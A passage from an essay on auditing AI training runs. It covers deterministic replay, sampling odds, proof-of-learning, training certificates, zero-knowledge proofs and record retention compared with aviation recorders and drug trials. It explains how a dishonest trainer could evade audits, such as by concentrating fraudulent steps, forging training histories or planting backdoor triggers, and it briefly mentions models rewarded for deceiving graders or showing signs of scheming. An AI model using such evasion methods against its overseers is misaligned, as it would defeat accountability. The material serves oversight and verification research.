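Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model produces much of its own training data. Trainers often use one program to generate the rollouts quickly and another to update the weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that the two programs can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same text, even with the same weights. The update depends on these probabilities, so the mismatch affects what the model learns. The paper removes the mismatch by making both programs add numbers in the same order.

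In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS, which develops software for running language models, reports training an eight-billion-weight model twice with reinforcement learning and getting identical training curves. Its deterministic method slowed text generation by about 34%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version by another company. The identical curves are good evidence that the two runs matched, though comparing the final weights would be a stricter test.

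*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which applies reproducible builds to AI models, concludes from such results that bit-exact reproducibility is "a tractable engineering problem". That is a fair conclusion about the arithmetic, but many rollouts now depend on events outside the trainer's computers, which better arithmetic cannot repeat.

Suppose a model is learning to book travel and searches an airline's website for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. It finds one for $140, chooses it and earns a reward. When a verifier repeats the task six months later, the price has changed or the flight no longer exists, so the model sees a different page, takes different actions and earns a different reward. The weights then diverge from the recorded ones even if all the arithmetic is exact. The same happens if the model uses a search engine, an online database or another company's AI model that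 has since changed. Some actions, such as sending an email or buying a ticket, would also be unwise to repeat just for an audit.

The trainer can avoid this by storing every response the model receives and feeding them back during the replay. This works only if the model makes the same requests in the same order. If a rounding difference changes one word of a search query, no stored response will match it. A full replay therefore needs deterministic arithmetic and complete recordings, including errors, delays that affected the result, and the scores from any outside grader.

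A verifier could use less compute by taking the stored rollouts and rewards as given and repeating only the weight updates. This could show whether the updates followed from the rollouts, but not whether the model produced those rollouts. If a trainer wrote a rollout by hand that makes the model look good, added it to the record and trained on it, the replay would still match the original run.

Even a full replay relies on the trainer's copy of the responses from outside systems. If the trainer changed the price on an airline's web page from $140 to $90 before the model saw it, and stored the altered page, the replay would still match the record. To expose the change, the verifier would need a copy of the page from the airline or from an independent service that carried the traffic.

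## Checking a sample of steps instead of the whole run

A verifier who lacks the resources to repeat a whole training run can repeat a small, randomly chosen part of it. Clinical trials have a comparable practice called source data verification. The sponsor sends monitors to the clinics to compare entries in the trial's database with source documents such as patients' charts and laboratory printouts. Many sponsors used to check every entry, but since 2013 the FDA has encouraged them to concentrate on the data and clinics where errors would do the most harm.

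Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, measured the effect of source data verification in 1,168 trials. About 3.7% of the data changed after entry, and source data verification led to changes in only 1.1% of all the data. That is a good argument for sampling when errors are accidental, because a few wrong blood pressure readings among thousands barely change an average. But a dishonest trainer chooses where to put the false steps, and may need only a few to plant a hidden behaviour.

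### How likely a random check is to catch a false step

Suppose a verifier repeats each training step with probability $p$, and $k$ of the steps are false, meaning that the trainer did something other than what the record describes. Each false step escapes with probability $1-p$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the verifier repeats a random 1% of the steps, it has about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 false steps, and a 99% chance if there are 459. A single false step has only a 1% chance of being caught. These probabilities don't depend on the length of the run, so 250 false steps are as easy to detect among a million as among ten thousand, although the verifier has to repeat a hundred times as many steps.

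The formula assumes that the verifier selects each step independently, that the trainer can't predict the selection, and that a check recognises every false step it covers. If the verifier instead repeats one continuous stretch that makes up 1% of the run, and the 250 false steps are consecutive, the chance of catching any of them falls from 92% to about 1%. If a check recognises a false step only with probability $q$, then $p$ in the formula becomes $pq$.

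A trainer can exploit the formula by concentrating the fraud. It will probably be caught if it spreads 250 undeclared documents across 250 batches, but it has a 99% chance of escaping detection if it puts them all in one.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, proof-of-learning, in 2021. It was meant to help a company prove that it had trained a model and not stolen it. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the trainer hands over its checkpoints, data and settings, and the verifier retrains a few selected segments from one checkpoint to the next. Honest retraining rarely gives identical weights, so the verifier compares the error with the distance that the weights moved:

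$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints at the two ends of the segment, $\hat W_i$ is the verifier's result and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the verifier's result is 0.2 away from the recorded checkpoint, the ratio is about 0.02.

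The method only had to defeat thieves who used less computing than the original trainer, but other researchers soon found ways to forge a training history with little computing. A thief could pick supposedly random starting weights that were already close to the stolen model's. The thief could also add noise to the training examples so that each update moved the weights in a chosen direction, or get a similar effect by reordering genuine examples. Another way was to join the beginning of one run to the end of another and hide the jump with invented checkpoints.

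### Sampling chips to find hidden runs

Proof-of-learning tests a history that the trainer presents, so it can't reveal a run that the trainer keeps secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses this problem by sampling chips. The chip firmware described earlier would save and hash the weights at random times, because a trainer who knew the times could swap in false weights just beforehand. For every hash that an inspector finds, the trainer must produce a training history that leads to the hashed weights.

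The number of chips to inspect follows from the same formula. If a trainer with 100,000 chips keeps 314 of them busy for a year on a secret run, a chip picked at random has a 0.314% chance of being one of the 314. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, that chip has a 95% chance of having saved at least one in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence, and a 90% chance of catching the run requires 771 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would occupy about 10 such chips, and catching it would take 24,300 inspections. Sampling is therefore better suited to very large runs.

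Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch for training runs of $10^{25}$ operations among ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the calculation assumes inspectors know about every chip. Some chips would also need exemptions, because the firmware can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing.

### Proof-of-training-data

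Shavit's design also needs a way to tell a true training history from a forged one. Shavit, Choi and Duvenaud worked on this problem, which they called proof-of-training-data, in the paper that proposed the training transcript. They wanted a method that would work even against a trainer with as much time and computing power as anyone could realistically have.

One defence against invented training histories is to take the random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. A trainer can't design an example to push the weights in a certain direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when that example comes up. It also can't swap the dataset afterwards, because changing even one letter would give a completely different order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints.

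To test for such a match, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. They measure this memorisation of a text $d$ by a model with weights $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average error on unseen texts} - \text{error on } d$$

If the trainer used $d$ between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, $M$ should jump at the sixth. The verifier needs to test only a small share of the texts and doesn't have to retrain anything.

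The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and tested 1% of the texts. The joined runs and invented checkpoints were clearly detectable because they lacked the expected memorisation. The test could also detect when the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. These tests used only 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, although retraining suspicious segments requires additional computing.

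Undeclared data are much harder to find, because a verifier can't test for a text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one segment, the weights moved unusually far, which would give a verifier a reason to retrain that segment. They acknowledge that a modest amount added to a few segments would escape detection, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training, so nobody can fix their order in advance.

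### Allowing for differences between machines

Retraining a segment on different hardware again raises the question of how much difference to tolerate. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. Honest runs on different GPUs first establish how much the gradients normally vary. The company then commits to its checkpoints and other evidence, after which a committee replays randomly chosen intervals and compares its gradients with the company's. The company puts down a deposit, which it loses if the committee catches it cheating.

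Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights because later operations in a training step can shrink the traces of tampering. With fixed settings, fewer than 0.5% of honest checks failed. They also tried an attack that stays within the tolerance and changes the model's answers to chosen questions. The attack succeeded in at least one setting against each of two earlier methods, proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, but their own method stopped it in every setting. However, they chose both the attack and the settings, so independent attackers might do better. Their method added 14.3% to the total computing. By design, it accepts any deviation too small to distinguish from normal variation.

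### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids differences between machines by replaying steps on the trainer's own hardware, moments after the original computation. A program that runs alongside the training software chooses the steps, repeats them and writes a signed certificate. An outsider can check the certificate on an ordinary processor without seeing the data or the training method.

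Before each step, the program records short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state, along with hashes of the batch. After the step, it records the new fingerprints and then draws a random number to decide whether to repeat the step. Because the draw comes last, the trainer can't find out which steps will go unchecked before the fingerprints are recorded. In the tests, the program repeated 1% of steps. For each repeat, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared update on the recorded batch and compares the results.

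The program signs every entry and links it to the previous one in a hash chain. It uses each signing key once and derives the next from it, so someone who steals a key can't forge earlier signatures. The fingerprints before each step must also match those after the previous step, which prevents the trainer from adding an extra update between two recorded steps.

Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow. The program instead multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random numbers and hashes the much smaller result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. To take a tiny example, if a row contains the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the narrow matrix is a single column with 0.5 in every place, the result is

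$$0.5 \times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 5$$

Changing the 2 to a 3 gives 5.5, so the trainer has to alter at least two weights to keep the result at 5. With 100 random columns, the trainer has to alter at least 101 weights in the same row. A verifier who later receives the released model can repeat the multiplication and look for the result in the certificate. Finding it there connects the model to the recorded run.

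The batch gets two kinds of hash. One covers the whole batch and fixes its contents. The other covers every short run of tokens of a set length, so someone with a particular text can check whether it was in the training data. A researcher could use it to check that a benchmark's questions were absent, although a reworded question would have different hashes and go unnoticed. The trainer must also package the update as a self-contained program, limited in size so that the trainer can't hide a second dataset inside it.

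Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, split across two GPUs, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. In separate tests, they secretly added, removed or replaced training sequences. Repeating 1% of the steps was almost certain to detect as many changed sequences as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But they spread these changes evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random sampling.

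### What Training Witnesses has to assume

The main weakness is that the checking program runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its secrets or modify it unnoticed. They call this an engineering assumption, and their proof doesn't establish it. The working version protects its keys by scrambling the program's code, a technique called white-box cryptography. Cryptographers have broken many such schemes, including the early one that Liu and Sharma cite.

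In a brief security test of their own, they gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a false certificate that would pass the check. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They don't claim the protection is exhaustive, and there was no full professional audit. For the formal proof, they assume a stronger connection based on the cryptographic proofs discussed below, but that connection would be slower.

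Their proven guarantee is also weaker than $1-(1-p)^k$ in some cases. A replay compares the entire optimizer state, so it would normally catch undeclared data, which change the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. But a trainer might leave the optimizer state correct and edit the weights directly, choosing changes that the sketch misses. The only remaining check is then a comparison of one randomly chosen weight. If the edit affects 1,000 of two billion weights, that check has a one in two million chance of picking one of them.

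The experiments suggest that this attack is difficult in practice. Liu and Sharma optimised changes to a model with 100 million weights, trying to alter its answers on chosen texts without altering the sketch. The sketch revealed every attempt they reported, but a company with months to prepare might find a better attack.

The proof also assumes that the checks are independent and that the trainer can't keep trying until the random selection misses every false step. Each run therefore gets a single-use number, and abandoning the run counts as a failure. By the formula, a trainer with 250 false steps escapes detection about once in 12 runs, and one with a single false step escapes 99 times in 100. Liu and Sharma are therefore wrong that success would take 100 full runs on average, which is their reason for calling repeated attempts impractical. This makes the rule against abandoned runs essential,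 but large runs by honest trainers also stop often, as Meta's restarts with OPT-175B showed. A trainer would need a way to resume from a checkpoint while keeping the abandoned steps in the record.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The methods so far detect cheating with some probability. A zero-knowledge proof offers a cryptographic guarantee instead. It lets a trainer convince a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data used. If the proof covered every training step, the verifier wouldn't need to trust the trainer's hardware or see the model's weights.

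The prover first commits to all the numbers in the computation and rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers. A method called sumcheck then lets the verifier check the arithmetic without redoing it. To check a claimed sum of about a million products, the verifier sends 20 random numbers, one at a time, and the prover answers each with a short formula that must agree with its previous answer. If the claimed sum is false, the prover will almost certainly have to keep making false claims to stay consistent, and the verifier can detect the last one by comparing it with the committed data.

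Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Low-rank fine-tuning reduces computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Even so, the proof took about 1,000 times as long as the step. One reason is that many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 16 or fewer. Another is that the proof has to account for every intermediate result. For a single step with a model of seven billion weights, the prover allocated 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.

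Proving ordinary training is harder because all the weights change. One system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with only ten million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

### Whether a large run could be proved

Baker and colleagues estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive, so verifying a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who cite this estimate, argue that it is right for existing methods but that a different design could reduce the trainer's extra cost to between 2 and 10%.

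In this design, the trainer first commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During the run, its GPUs hash selected intermediate results from each layer at every step and publish the roots of Merkle trees built from these hashes. When the auditor challenges a step, the trainer loads the stored weights and repeats the step on its own GPUs. It then proves that the results match the earlier hashes and that randomly chosen parts of the calculation are correct. For a large matrix multiplication, it might prove only a few entries of the result. The proof would also use the GPU's own number formats, whereas earlier systems prove a rounded version of the calculation that differs from what the GPU did.

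These commitments come from the trainer, which could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. The design therefore includes network taps, which are devices owned by the auditor that copy and hash the messages passing between the trainer's machines. In large runs the machines constantly exchange gradients and other results, so an invented run would also have to match this traffic. As a weaker alternative, network cards with signed software could record the messages, but the auditor would then have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

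Taps can't see messages between GPUs inside the same server. The auditor also has to work out which bytes on the cable match which numbers in the training step, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the central open engineering problem.

The estimates of 500,000 times and 2 to 10% measure different things. The larger one is for proving the training computation with existing methods, while the smaller one covers only the extra work during training, most of which comes from making the arithmetic deterministic. It leaves out the work of producing the proofs afterwards. The reduction in work also depends on proving only a small sample of steps, so the auditor again relies on probability to find a false one. The new design may well be practical, but it doesn't show that the older estimate for proving the complete run is wrong.

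Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept is possible in about three years, and list 13 problems that still need solving. Storage is one practical limit. For a model with 405 billion weights, keeping the weights from the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. An auditor could challenge an older step only if the trainer had kept far more data or repeated the training from an earlier checkpoint.

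The design also excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with ordinary pre-training because it is simpler and every later model depends on it. They expect to add the rest without redesigning the system. But they acknowledge that the most capable models increasingly rely on both techniques, so even a successful first version would leave much of a modern training run unverified.

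### Proving a property of the finished model

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving a model's test score instead of its training. The trainer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them without revealing the weights. Because the trainer commits before the texts are chosen, it can't adjust the model to suit them. The proof takes the same amount of computation however many steps the training took.

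The reported proof times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. An auditor could check the result in under half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof might take longer. The trainer must also commit to the weights once, which takes several minutes even for the smaller models. The proof uses a rounded copy of the weights, which could score slightly differently from the original.

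The method proves a test result, although its full name includes the words "proof of training". An auditor could use it to confirm that a model predicts medical texts well or refuses certain requests. An auditor could also use it to test a text suspected of being in the training data, since an unusually low error suggests that the trainer used it. But a trainer could reach the same score with licensed or pirated books, and the proof would not show which were used. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a general guarantee of safety or provenance.

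### Following a declared procedure

For some rules, confirming that a trainer followed its declared procedure would be enough. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and regulators currently depend on those developers to report the figure. A reliable proof of the amount of computation would show whether a model was over the threshold.

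A matching replay does not show that the model is safe. The replay will match even if the trainer declared a dataset containing poisoned examples, or a reward program that gives a model high scores for deceiving its graders. Similarly, a monitor in a drug trial can confirm that every blood pressure in the database matches the patient's chart, but somebody still has to analyse the results to find out whether the drug is harmful.

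## How long records are kept and what triggers their preservation

A verifier can replay a training step or search a dataset only if the trainer still has the data. Some recorders are designed to overwrite their oldest entries because they have little space. Cockpit voice recorders work this way, and American investigators argued for decades that the recordings were too short.

### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

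The voice recorders that US airliners began to carry in 1966 kept the last 30 minutes of audio. The NTSB asked for two hours in 1996, and by 2008 the FAA had issued a rule that satisfied the request. Two hours is usually enough after a crash, because the crash cuts the recorder's power. After a less serious event, the recorder still has power and keeps recording over the evidence until somebody switches it off.

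In July 2017 an Air Canada A320 at San Francisco lined up to land on a taxiway where four other airliners were waiting. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two of them before climbing. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The NTSB's *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018) counted 14 such losses since 2003 and recommended recorders that hold 25 hours.

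In other cases the flight went on too long for the recorder to keep the relevant audio. In 2009 the pilots of Northwest flight 188 lost contact with controllers for 77 minutes and flew past their destination. They blamed "cockpit distractions". The flight lasted another two hours and 11 minutes, so neither its 30-minute recorder nor a two-hour one could have shown what had distracted them.

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off. The cabin lost pressure, but the crew landed safely. The recorder kept running and overwrote the audio from the flight. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the surviving audio begins about 80 minutes after the panel came off, when the aircraft had been on the ground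 for more than an hour. The airline's manual required pilots to cut the recorder's power as soon as possible after securing the aircraft, but they didn't, and mechanics arrived too late to save the recording. Without it, the NTSB couldn't establish why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to talk to each other over the intercom. The NTSB listed more than 20 investigations since October 2018 that overwritten recordings had hampered.

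The EU already required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large aircraft built from 2021. In May 2024, the US Congress passed a law requiring them on airliners built from 16 May 2025. Existing airliners need them by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. On 2 February 2026, the FAA issued its own rule for new aircraft, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production*, which also covers many smaller aircraft, starting in 2027 or 2029 depending on their weight.

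The extra memory is cheap. The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and put the total for new aircraft at $69.7 million over 20 years. It couldn't estimate how many accidents the recordings would prevent, so it calculated that preventing five deaths at any time in those 20 years would match the cost, at $13.7 million a life. This comparison slightly favors the longer recorders, because the FAA discounted future costs by 7% a year but didn't discount the value of lives saved in later years. On the other hand, it used the highest price for every recorder, which raised the cost estimate.

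Replacing recorders in existing aircraft would cost much more, about $582 million before discounting, because airlines would have to buy a whole new unit for around $25,000 instead of paying only the price difference. The FAA therefore left existing aircraft out of its own rule. AI trainers would face a similar difference, since changing the logging software before a run takes some engineering time, but recreating records that nobody kept could mean repeating part of the run.

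Pilots objected to the longer recordings. Thirty-seven commenters raised privacy concerns, and some warned that crews who feared misinterpretation would speak less freely to each other, which could cause accidents. A 25-hour recording would also capture earlier flights unrelated to the event. The FAA replied that its regulations already forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that nobody had reported it misusing one. It concluded that the value to investigators outweighed the remaining concerns. But it said it has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the airline has it back, so pilots worried about their employers got little reassurance.

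### Surviving the crash and the hours afterwards

A flight recorder's memory sits in an armoured case. The current international standard, ED-112A, requires the case to protect the data through an impact shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. Many airliners also carry a quick access recorder, which airlines use to monitor routine flying. This second recorder isn't required by law and needs no armour. On flight 1282 both recorders survived, and the crash-protected data recorder held about 68 hours of data, more than the 25 hours the rules required.

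Deletion is a greater danger to a training record than fire or impact. Trainers routinely delete old checkpoints to free disk space, often automatically, and an administrator can erase a directory by mistake or on purpose. The equivalent of a flight recorder's armoured case is a second copy stored elsewhere, under an account whose holder doesn't take orders from the people running the training.

American law also requires the operator of an aircraft in a reportable accident or incident to preserve, as far as possible, the wreckage and all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance, including the recorders (eCFR, *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*). The duty lasts until the NTSB takes custody of the material or releases it (FindLaw's copy of the rule).

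People often aren't sure at first whether an event is reportable. In 2002 the NTSB recommended that crews secure the recording first and settle that question afterwards, and the FAA passed this advice on to airlines. The same approach would suit AI developers. If an evaluation gives an alarming result, for instance, staff could stop all deletion before debating whether the result is real.

Flight 1282 showed that such a procedure can easily fail when it depends on a busy crew. Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible for securing the recorder as well. In 2018, the NTSB argued that a longer loop was a useful second layer of protection because it gives people more time to act. But it conceded that in some of its cases the aircraft had operated for more than 25 hours before investigators learned of the event or understood its nature.

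Training software can preserve evidence automatically. It already measures the error at each step, so it could copy the latest checkpoints to protected storage whenever the error jumps, an evaluation crosses a set limit, or an engineer restarts the run from an earlier point. This method could miss faults that cause none of these events.

### A fault 108 days older than the accident

With a 25-hour recorder, investigators would have learned more about the crew's communication problems on flight 1282. They still wouldn't have learned why the door plug came off, because the cause was work done at Boeing's factory months earlier. Workers had to remove the four bolts securing the plug to open it, so that a contractor could replace damaged rivets beside it. Somebody closed it on 19 September 2023 without putting the bolts back. The NTSB concluded that the plug then moved upwards by fractions of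 an inch over many flights. The aircraft had made 154 flights by the time of the accident, and the quick access recorder held data for only the last nine.

Boeing's procedures required a removal record whenever workers disturbed a finished installation. Nobody created the record that would have led to an inspection of the closed plug. UPI (2024) reported that Boeing kept security footage from the factory for only 30 days. The video would have disappeared in October, more than two months before anyone knew there was something to investigate, so a duty to preserve evidence after an accident would have come too late to save it.

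Investigators reconstructed much of what happened from records made for other purposes. An online tracker showed managers discussing access to the rivets, and badge logs showed who had entered the work area. The most useful record was a photograph that one employee had texted to another on the evening of 19 September. It showed the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The NTSB could therefore establish roughly when the plug had been opened and closed, but it never identified who had done either.

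A fault in a model may stay hidden, like the missing bolts, rather than being obvious at once, like a crash. Suppose a few poisoned examples teach a model to leak passwords whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Nothing might look wrong during training or at release. Someone may discover the phrase a year later, after customers have fine-tuned the model for their own products and the trainer has used its answers to train a successor. The owl experiment showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mention it, so investigators may have to trace the fault back through two or three generations of models. By then a loop recorder would have overwritten the records of the training steps that caused it. The trainer therefore has to decide before a run which records to keep for years, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

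### How long drug companies keep trial data

Clinical trials have fixed retention periods for a similar reason. Questions about a drug can arise long after the last patient has left the trial. The usual American rule for drug trials requires sponsors and clinics to keep their records for two years after the FDA approves the drug. If the FDA never approves it, the two years start once the sponsor has ended the investigation and told the agency. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires the sponsor and the clinic to keep the trial's master file, which holds its essential documents, for at least 25 years after the trial ends.

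The American period starts late, which protects the records during the agency's review, but it may end before a slow side effect appears. The European one is simpler and much longer. A fixed period from the release date would suit AI poorly, because a model's descendants may stay in use after the model is withdrawn. Starting the period when the last known descendant goes out of use would make more sense. For open models, which anyone can copy and modify, nobody could determine that date, so the rule would also need a long fixed minimum.

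A retention period does not help if someone with access deletes the data. The FDA's *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024), a warning letter to a small drug company, describes a trial in which clinics used an online system to record certain patient assessments, which measured whether the drug worked. In March 2024 the FDA announced that it would inspect one of the clinics. Two days later, a contractor for the company deleted electronic data for all 47 participants, along with the audit trails.

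The company said the contractor had acted without consulting it, and the letter doesn't give the contractor's reason. Applied Therapeutics recovered the data for all but 11 tests from a backup, and it had PDF and paper copies of the scores. But the FDA said that without the original electronic data and their audit trails, it could not verify that the results were accurate and complete. It also found that some participants had received only 80% of the planned dose for several months in 2021, and that the company had reported the planned doses instead of the actual ones.

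Citeline's *Deleted Clinical Trial Data Derailed Applied Therapeutics' Govorestat NDA* reports that both problems contributed to the FDA's decision not to approve the drug, a treatment for the inherited disease galactosemia. A drug company that can't produce its data may lose the product, so it has a strong reason to look after the data. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually go on selling a model after losing a training record.

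The company later promised that contractors would no longer be able to delete files, and that the clinic and the sponsor would each hold the source data. Trainers also rely on contractors, who may write examples, grade answers or rent out computers. A duty to preserve records should therefore cover the contractors' copies and take effect before the trainer learns that an inspection is coming. The safest arrangement is for the storage system to block every deletion during the retention period, even if an administrator requests it.

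### What it would take to store a training run

Aviation can afford to record continuously because flight data take up so little space. A flight data recorder that stores 1,024 words of 12 bits each second needs, for 25 hours or 90,000 seconds,

$$1{,}024 \times 12 \times 90{,}000 \div 8 \approx 138 \text{ million bytes}$$

That is 138 megabytes, a small fraction of the memory in a cheap phone. One 16-bit copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes 810 gigabytes, nearly 6,000 times as much. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set aside 81 terabytes for the weights from the latest 100 steps, which they consider modest beside the storage that large clusters already have. But keeping the weights from every step of a million-step run would take 810 petabytes, 10,000 times as much.

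Those copies leave out the optimizer's state. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. Trainers commonly store these averages, and a more precise copy of the weights, as 32-bit numbers, so a complete checkpoint takes 12 bytes per weight, or 4.86 terabytes for this model. A million complete checkpoints would take 4.86 exabytes, six times as much as the weights-only copies.

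A hash of the weights takes 32 bytes, so a million hashes fit into 32 megabytes. The hashes can't restore any weights, but they make it possible to keep far fewer checkpoints. If the training is deterministic, someone can replay the steps from a stored checkpoint and use the hash for each step to confirm that the replay has reached the same weights as the original run.

The trainer then has to choose how far apart to space the permanent checkpoints. For a run of $T$ steps with a checkpoint of size $C$ every $s$ steps, the storage needed is

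$$\frac{T}{s} \times C$$

and recovering any given step requires a replay of fewer than $s$ steps. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, a million-step run leaves 200 of them, which take up 972 terabytes. The longest replay is about 0.5% of the run, so if the run cost $100 million, recovering a step would cost at most about $500,000 and half that on average. Halving the spacing would double the storage and halve the cost of a replay.

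Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that such a replay also requires the state of the program that feeds in the data, the random seeds, and details of how the chips added and rounded numbers. If the trainer does not store these, the hashes will probably not match, and the weights between checkpoints are lost.

Dense checkpoints are still useful for recent steps because they let engineers and auditors examine a problem without a replay. But if a million steps take 60 days, a window of 100 steps covers less than nine minutes, so an auditor would have to challenge a step almost at once. Keeping a complete checkpoint every 100 steps for the latest 10,000 steps would cover about 14 hours and take 486 terabytes. Someone who found a problem in the morning could then save the checkpoints from the night before.

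The training data take up little space. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, those tokens would take up 60 terabytes, less than the weights saved at 100 steps. Rollouts are also small. Ten million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each would take up two terabytes. There is a good case for keeping all of them, since nobody can reliably regenerate a rollout that depended on an outside website. The following plan combines these figures for one large run.

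| What the trainer keeps | How much of it | Size | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights | Every step | 32 MB | Full retention period |
| Decisions, settings, restarts and branches | Everything | Small by comparison | Full retention period |
| Rollouts | All ten million | 2 TB | Full retention period |
| Training text | All 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | Full retention period |
| Sparse checkpoints | Every 5,000 steps | 972 TB | Full retention period |
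| Dense checkpoints | Every 100 steps, for the latest 10,000 | 486 TB | Overwritten unless someone or something stops it |

The total is about 1.5 petabytes, less than 0.2% of the space needed to store the weights from every step. Second copies of everything except the dense checkpoints would bring the total to about 2.6 petabytes.

Besides evenly spaced checkpoints, the trainer should keep those from before and after each change of data, settings or scoring program, since an investigator is likely to look there first. Permanent checkpoints should be more frequent during reinforcement learning, because a replay is less reliable there and because Apollo expects signs of scheming to come and go during that stage. Reinforcement learning usually has far fewer steps than pre-training, so the extra storage is manageable. For a stage of 10,000 steps, a checkpoint every 100 steps would add another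 486 terabytes.

The log of decisions takes up almost no space, and nobody can recreate it. For flight 1282, the most important missing document was a removal record that would have taken a worker a few minutes to write. A trainer that stored every checkpoint but didn't record why an engineer removed a dataset at step 400,000 would have a similar gap.

Keeping records for years creates security and legal risks as well as storage costs. Every stored checkpoint is another copy of the model that someone could steal, although encrypting it and keeping it offline would reduce that risk. Datasets may contain personal information that privacy law requires the trainer to erase, or books whose publishers could use the stored copy as evidence in court. A trainer that expects a lawsuit may prefer to have a short retention policy in place beforehand, which is one reason to set the period by law rather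 than leave it to each company.

### What AI developers must keep

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law in this area. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation. This must include a description of the training process, where the data came from, how the provider selected them, and how much computation the training used. Free and open-source models are partly exempt. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with these duties, companies that sign should keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market.

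The Act also has a rule that resembles aviation's duty to preserve evidence, though it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The rule protects the deployed system, but the provider may already have deleted the checkpoints and data that explain its behaviour.

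New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require them to archive the training run.

All of these duties cover documents about training, not the checkpoints, datasets and rollouts themselves. A developer could describe its training accurately, keep the description for ten years, and delete every intermediate checkpoint on the day of release. If someone discovered a hidden behaviour two years later, investigators could read which kinds of data the developer had used, but they couldn't search the data for the trigger phrase or test an earlier checkpoint to see when the behaviour began.

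## Who may read the records and under what protections

A ten-year-old checkpoint can settle a dispute about a model only if someone outside the company is allowed to test it. Companies have good reason to be careful about granting access, because a training record contains trade secrets, other people's personal data and copies of the model itself. Aviation, medicine and open-source software have all had to decide who may read their records and what readers may do with them.

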